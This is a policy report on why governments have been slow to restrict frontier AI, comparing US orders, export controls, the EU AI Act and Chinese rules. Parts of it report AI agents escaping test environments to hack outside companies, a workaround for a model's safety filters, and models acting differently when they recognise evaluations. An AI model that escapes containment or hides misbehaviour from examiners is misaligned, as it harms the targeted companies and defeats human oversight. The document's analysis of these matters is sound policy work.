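# Why governments have been slow to restrict dangerous AI development, and how the effort compares with nuclear and other dual-use controls

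## What it means to restrict dangerous AI development

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build such models, most of them in the United States, with Chinese rivals not far behind. By late 2026, the leaders of several of these companies, many of their researchers and some governments had publicly said that building more powerful AI could end in catastrophe. Yet almost no law anywhere stops an AI project because of that risk. Two central disputes in AI policy are now why governments have held back and whether restrictions on AI could be modeled on the controls that states built for nuclear, biological and chemical technology.

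A restriction is a government measure that forbids, delays, caps or licenses the development or release of an AI system. A law that only requires a company to hand over information is not a restriction, though it may help lead to one. Many people who want governments to act ask for pacing, which means deliberately slowing progress at the frontier without necessarily stopping it. Most of them ultimately fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration also uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, which makes some official speeches easy to misread.

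### From chips to release

Frontier models depend on AI chips, often called GPUs, which come almost entirely from a few fabrication plants. Those plants rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. A government can license exports of the machines or the chips, count chips as they leave the plant, or limit how many a plant makes. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) judges that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours an international halt, and much of the detailed writing on how to restrict AI comes from people with that aim.

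The developer, or a cloud company it pays, then installs the chips in a data centre. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, whereas a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. Training is therefore easier to detect, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this. According to the paper, a site with 100,000 high-end chips is hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. The paper treats detection at 1,000 chips as uncertain and predicts that it would become quite difficult below 100.

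A developer also needs data and staff. Companies collect vast amounts of text, code and images, and copyright and privacy law already apply to this collection, though for reasons largely unrelated to catastrophic risk. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, broadly divides the staff's work into engineering, which covers writing the code and overseeing the training, and research, which covers choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A state could forbid particular lines of research or keep track of the fairly small number of people able to advance the most capable systems. Barnett expects such rules to become much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

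In the training run the chips adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. Thresholds are attractive because regulators can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. After the main run, developers use further examples and rewards to turn the raw model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks on its own. A rule that counts only the main run leaves out this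 post-training, which also adds capability.

The company, and sometimes outsiders, then test the model. A government could make outside testing compulsory, or order a halt when a model shows a particular ability, such as copying itself to other computers. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and a rule that applies only at release would not cover that use.

A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, which lets it turn customers away and fix faults. Or it can publish open weights, parameters that anyone can copy and run and that the company cannot recall. Even for a model that stays private, Barnett doubts that one state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy, since the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. Once a model has been trained, a government would have to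 monitor inference, the running of the finished model, on far smaller sets of chips than training requires.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technology behind each of these measures. "High" means no technical hurdles remain, and "low" means there is no working prototype. The grades are preliminary and don't reflect whether a legislature would agree to the measures.

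| Stage | What a government could do | Readiness, per Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip making | Control equipment and materials | Medium |
| Chip making | Shut a plant in a way that others can verify | High |
| Chip sales | Track shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Data centre | Inspect sites periodically | High |
| Data centre | Require chips that report their own location | Low |
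| Research | Ban defined lines of work on algorithms | Medium |
| Training | Define a compute threshold | High |
| Training | Enforce limits through the chips themselves | Low |
| Testing | Require outside or government evaluation | High |
| Release | Limit open weights | High |

The low grades fall mostly where the hardware or software would have to enforce the rule without an inspector present.

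### From voluntary tests to prohibition

Governments can intervene lightly or strictly at any of these points. At the mild end, a company lets a public body test its model but remains free to ignore the result. A disclosure duty is stricter because it requires the company to publish a safety plan or report dangerous incidents, though the company may still build what it likes. Compulsory audits add an outside assessment, but the auditor has no veto.

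Restriction proper begins with licensing, under which a developer must show that a project is acceptable and may not proceed until an official agrees. Barnett and colleagues describe one such plan, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2024), which combines licences tied to compute thresholds with a treaty to hold off superintelligence for two decades. A cap makes training above a set amount of compute unlawful for everybody, so officials don't have to judge individual models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a temporary cap, a "Compute Pause Button", which would need technical limits on chips, a way of tracing them and legal force together.

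Prohibition is the strictest form of restriction, and its supporters usually want to ban a particular kind of system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supported doing it. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

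Barnett argues that a state needs largely the same apparatus to slow or steer AI development as to halt it, because in each case it must be able to see who is training which systems. Regimes that rely on legal liability or companies' own reports can do without most of this apparatus, but they give much less assurance of compliance. A state that wants to enforce a short delay with confidence may therefore need nearly as much inspection as it would for a ban.

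Much of the vocabulary comes from older fields. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Non-proliferation covers efforts to stop a dangerous technology spreading to more states or groups. An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to sell or transfer listed goods or knowledge abroad. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The best-known example is safeguards, the accounting and inspection system that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs for civilian nuclear material. AI companies also use "safeguards" to mean the filters on their models. In American law, preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter.

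### Misuse, loss of control and accident

Which measure makes sense depends on the danger. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm, for example to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Loss of control means that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. Barnett and colleagues treat human extinction as the most extreme outcome of that danger. The underlying fault is misalignment, a gap between what the developers wanted and what the system does, and alignment research is the attempt to close it. An accident means that the system causes harm by mistake, without anyone intending it and without the system working against its operators. For example, software that balances an electricity network might misread a fault and black out a region.

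A state can reduce misuse by limiting who gets access to a model, and above all whether its weights become public. Such limits do little about loss of control, which could begin inside the company before any release, so people who worry about it tend to favour limits on training and internal use. Accidents most resemble the failures that regulators of aircraft and medicines already handle by approving a product for a particular purpose and holding someone responsible for the damage. Some cases fit more than one category. If a model cheats on a test and does damage in the process, the incident is both an accident and a small loss of control. Barnett and colleagues also list war between rivals and extreme concentration of power, and a badly designed restriction could arguably worsen both.

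### The warnings of 2026

A danger may be called "known" because somebody has observed it or only because well-placed people expect it, and the disclosures of 2026 included both kinds.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to a group of large firms and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix the flaws first. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the announcement pushed the Trump administration into the role of gatekeeper for new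 models.

This was fairly solid evidence, because the programs' maintainers could check the flaws and had already patched the examples Anthropic described. But it concerned only misuse, and only in one field. It also gave opponents of restriction an argument, since defenders needed the same ability that made the model dangerous.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June, warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. This had not yet happened, but Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May. On a recurring test in which models speed up a small training program, the average speedup had risen within a year from about threefold to about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic conceded that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost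 certainly overstated the gain in productivity, and that its models were still much worse than people at choosing goals.

Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. The following Monday, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

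On 21 July, OpenAI said that AI agents under internal evaluation had left their test environment and broken into outside companies' systems (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic soon found similar cases of its own. The damage appears to have been limited, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Even so, the worry about loss of control was now based partly on actual incidents.

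A week later, on 28 July, employees of the competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of "the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society might need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist.

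*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a first-day copy of the open letter's signatory list, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330 and Google 191. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324. The researcher Andrew Trask compared an early count with staff numbers from LinkedIn and calculated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Those shares are small, but the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

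Agreement on the wording hid a wide range of views. The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the text downplayed the chance of destroying civilisation. The statement is good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow AI development, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

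The warnings grew blunter in September. On the 3rd, sponsors of state AI laws called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, because the technology would probably move faster than government action (New York State Assembly, 2026). On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that earlier warnings had not reached such an audience.

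Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and, like Coxon, had signed the July statement, replied that Coxon was right. His personal judgement was that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is more than 10 per cent, and he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), acknowledged that outsiders cannot validate such warnings, and reported critics' view that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that favour incumbents. The charge has some force against companies preparing to sell shares, but less against a researcher who had just quit.

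Doubts about whether a ban could work predate all of these models. In "Accelerating AI" (2010), the law professor John McGinnis argued against relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a technology, largely because states could not be sure that their rivals had given it up too. In "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy found no precedent for permanently relinquishing a technology with so many uses, and did not think the idea viable. All three wrote before training a leading model required tens of thousands of scarce chips, and most current proposals for restriction depend on that requirement.

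## What governments have done so far

By December 2026 governments had issued many orders, laws, declarations and pledges about advanced AI, but few of these measures let an official stop a developer. Since August the European Commission has been able to demand that a company take a model off the EU market. China makes companies pass a security assessment before they open a chatbot to the public. The United States has no law written to let officials stop a developer, but in June its government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for more than two weeks.

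### The United States before Mythos

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, the order required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold and share their safety test results, but it gave officials no power to block a project. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

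The new administration set out its own approach that July, in a plan reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It treated this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, and proposed more research and better tests. It argued that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI was too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage". The government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes the aim as winning a race for "global dominance". In December 2025 the administration issued a further order against state AI laws.

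### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April made this position harder to hold. Officials began work on an executive order about models that are good at hacking, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he did not want to jeopardise that. The cancelled version would have asked companies to give the government up to 90 days to review powerful new models, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. On 2 June, Trump signed a shorter order without ceremony, which reduced the review period to up to 30 days.

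Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, and may help officials choose those partners.

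All these steps are voluntary for the company. The order also does not allow this part to be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Observers disagreed about who had won. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the shorter window the industry's latest victory in its effort to avoid heavier oversight. The newsletter Transformer, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, saw a victory for the officials who had revived the order, including chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had tried to stop it. Both views can be right, since the final text was much weaker than the draft but still went further than Sacks's side wanted.

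There is more agreement about the gaps. The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, or that resisted its operators' control, would not qualify on that ground alone. Dave Kasten, one of the policy specialists Transformer quoted, thought the 30 days a reasonable compromise but asked what the government would learn about models that a company was using internally. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

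Dean Ball, another specialist, had the opposite objection, that the order was a step towards a licensing regime. He also called it "egregious" that the administration was classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary system. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement of its own.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's filters, and their report reached the government.

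On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placing both models under export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including its own employees, and would face penalties for not complying. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked the company to pause the release, without success, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another official told Fox Business that the company's response to the problem had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

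Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow way around the filters did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that almost no new frontier model could be released under that standard. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

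The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic in a letter to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers the next day. It had been offline for 18 days, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026).

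In return, Anthropic trained a new filter. It reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, dedicated staff, and computing power for government tests.

On the public evidence, the technical case for the controls looks weak. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic is an interested party, and the government never published its own evidence. The episode still showed that the US government can have a frontier model withdrawn within hours. The order of 2 June did not prevent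 this, because its clause against licensing limits only what that order authorises, and Lutnick used existing export-control powers.

A request from the government can also be enough. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers because officials had asked it to, Axios reported. Neither measure applied to training. Officials were worried about foreign hackers and spies, not about AI escaping human control.

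### What the deadlines produced

The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the classified test and the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official confirmed only that it was final (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot tell whether a participating company has agreed to anything demanding.

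Some secrecy is defensible, since a public list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes two narrower criticisms. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check for errors, and officials have published no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive powerful models early. The group proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the national standards agency publish the criteria for partners, while cleared officials would still make the final decision.

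Trump summoned company leaders to the White House amid the alarm of September. On the 29th, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

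On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The new term makes it harder to draft a ban on superintelligence in the older sense, because federal agencies now use the word for ordinary products. Within days, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

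### Why Trump and Johnson refuse limits

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 15 September that Congress could not impose an AI moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". He thought the industry's talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated, and said companies that wanted to slow down were free to do so and could "self-regulate". Trump went further and called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Both men's remarks appear in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

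A week later, at the United Nations, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won superintelligence would win outright, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). At the signing of the accord with the companies, Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with them rather than regulate them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

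These arguments partly conflict, because if the danger is a hoax, there is no need to point to the government's power over the companies. Still, the events of June support Trump's claim about that power fairly well, at least for releases. Johnson's faith in self-regulation is harder to reconcile with the warning in *Pacing the Frontier* that competition discourages companies from slowing down alone. His point about China is the most serious of the three, and many supporters of restriction accept some version of it.

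Not all Republicans shared the president's view. Senator Thom Tillis, who was about to retire, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to draft the rules first, and said Congress might then write some of them into law.

### The bills in Congress

None of the main federal proposals had become law by early December. They differ considerably in how much authority they would give the government.

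The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework, including information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". It would also give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models by agreement with some companies, $100 million a year and the job of licensing independent auditors. Each frontier developer would have to hire one to check whether the company was following its own plan and whether the plan was good enough.

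Under the June draft, a company could ignore the auditor's advice. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version to be introduced would require the company to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. That change would turn a disclosure law into something close to a restriction, since an auditor could presumably decide that a project should not go ahead. The bill would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Several safety groups opposed it, House Democrats signalled that they would too, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

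Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed that the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI for the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, propose requiring powerful models to have a "kill switch" and letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut them down. This power would apply to models that already exist, so it would do less about a training run whose dangers nobody has yet discovered.

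Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were still drafting an AI bill in September. Aides said it would build on an earlier measure on AI innovation and accountability. Thune thought the bill was the "right approach" but was not sure it would gain any support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle it, opposed light regulation and demanded strong federal standards with independent testing.

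A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September would go much further than any of these. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public. The new department would also work with the State Department on an international ban.

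Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the two deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he favoured "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

The companies disagree on whether the government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's June policy blueprint called for mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models but would not let CAISI "approve or block deployments". Anthropic wants rules that would let the government block a release.

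After the November elections, Democrats are due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes how lawmakers are preparing. Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are forming the first congressional caucus on the safety of advanced AI. Whitesides rejects the idea that the only options are doing nothing and banning AI altogether. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. President Trump could still veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

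### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in writing restrictive powers into law. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The preamble lists dangers that many national governments still describe only in speeches, such as models that help people make weapons, are hard for humans to control, copy themselves, or train other models.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who places a new general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act puts further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model above a compute threshold. They must test these models, including by deliberately attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

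The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 it can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Transformer reported that the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in June.

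The Commission does not appear to have used its power to withdraw a model, but it has had that power for only four months, and the threat of withdrawal can influence developers even if it is never carried out. The larger limit is that the power applies only to the European market. A developer in California could respond to a withdrawal by leaving that market and continuing to train and use the model at home. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the threshold.

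In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, due in August 2026, would move to as late as December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products would move to August 2028. The delays matter much more to employers and manufacturers than to frontier developers, whose duties had already begun. The proposal suggests that the EU now worries about the cost of its own rules.

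### China

China has had a binding control on release since 15 August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion. Regulators can therefore keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but their main concern is what the system tells people, especially about politics. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so under these rules a laboratory could in principle train a very dangerous model without permission.

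Chinese officials have discussed a general AI law for years. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. On 3 November 2026, the national economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. "Whole life cycle" would presumably include training, which the 2023 rules leave out. But standards can range from advice to legal requirements, so it is unclear from the announcement whether any official could halt a project.

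Chinese official language has become much more direct. That same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't bind any company, but it is evidence that Chinese officials may now treat the danger as a legitimate subject, while the American president calls it a hoax.

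### Britain, the summits and the United Nations

Britain acknowledged the danger early but has been slow to legislate. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to place binding rules on the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government repeated the aim that July when it set out its legislative programme, but then postponed the bill. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models with the companies' consent but cannot forbid a release. According to Anthropic, it was among the bodies that spent weeks trying to break Fable's filters before the June release.

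Britain also held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. As written, this goes beyond what most governments require, but each company sets its own limits and no state enforces them. The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted the emphasis to investment and economic benefits, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement. India hosted another summit in February 2026.

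In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy, and the dialogue gives governments a place to compare approaches. Neither can inspect a company or prohibit a model.

| Government or body | Dates | What officials acknowledged | What they adopted | Does it bind? | Can it stop a project? |
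|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Biden | Oct 2023 – Jan 2025 | Serious risks to safety and security | Order 14110: reports on large training runs and tests | Yes, until rescinded | No |
| United States, Trump | June 2026 | Security risks from models skilled at hacking | Order 14409: voluntary testing and early access | Not on companies | No |
| United States, Trump | 12–30 June 2026 | Risk that foreign users would get round a model's filters | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Release, in practice; not training |
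| United States, Trump | Sept 2026 | Need for company controls, though Trump called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax" | Accord with six companies | No | No |
| European Union | In force Aug 2024; model duties Aug 2025; enforcement Aug 2026 | Weapons, loss of control, self-copying models | AI Act | Yes | Sale in the EU; not training elsewhere |
| China | Rules Aug 2023; legislative plans and *Qiushi* essay Nov 2026 | Content risks; later, a possible threat to human survival | Security assessment before public release | Yes | Public release; not training |
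| Britain | Institute Nov 2023; bill promised July 2024 | Possible catastrophic harm | Testing by consent; bill postponed | No | No |
| International summits | Nov 2023 – Feb 2026 | Possible catastrophic harm | Declarations and company pledges | No | Only if a company stops itself |
| United Nations | Aug 2025 onwards | Need for shared scientific evidence | Scientific panel and annual dialogue | No | No |

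## Uncertain evidence and the speed of change

A government can accept that AI might be dangerous and still not know what to forbid, or when. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody can foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

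After the Bletchley summit, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. In January 2025, the report described an "evidence dilemma" for AI. AI can gain new abilities suddenly, so officials often have to decide before much scientific evidence exists. Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if officials wait for proof, the danger may arrive too quickly for anyone to prepare.

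Neither version settles which mistake is worse. Drug and aircraft regulators reduce the problem by testing each product before approving it, and most proposals for AI also start with testing.

### What tests can establish

A capability test gives a model a hard task and records whether it succeeds. Failure is reassuring because it suggests an upper limit on what the model can do, but frontier models now fail too few tasks for this to work well. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's June release. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based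 that judgement partly on trends across earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

By September Anthropic's own information mattered more. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, supplemented by a few of METR's own tests. Anthropic was running out of hard tests too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's assessment, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning they could no longer tell strong models apart.

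It is harder still to test whether a model would misbehave if it could. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and recognition is becoming more common. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to find cases where treating a situation as a test shapes the model's choice. It found this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for barely estimating how recognition changed the model's behaviour. Recognition could make behaviour better or worse during a test. A model might hide bad behaviour from its examiners, or it might break into a computer because it believes the computer is not real.

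Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

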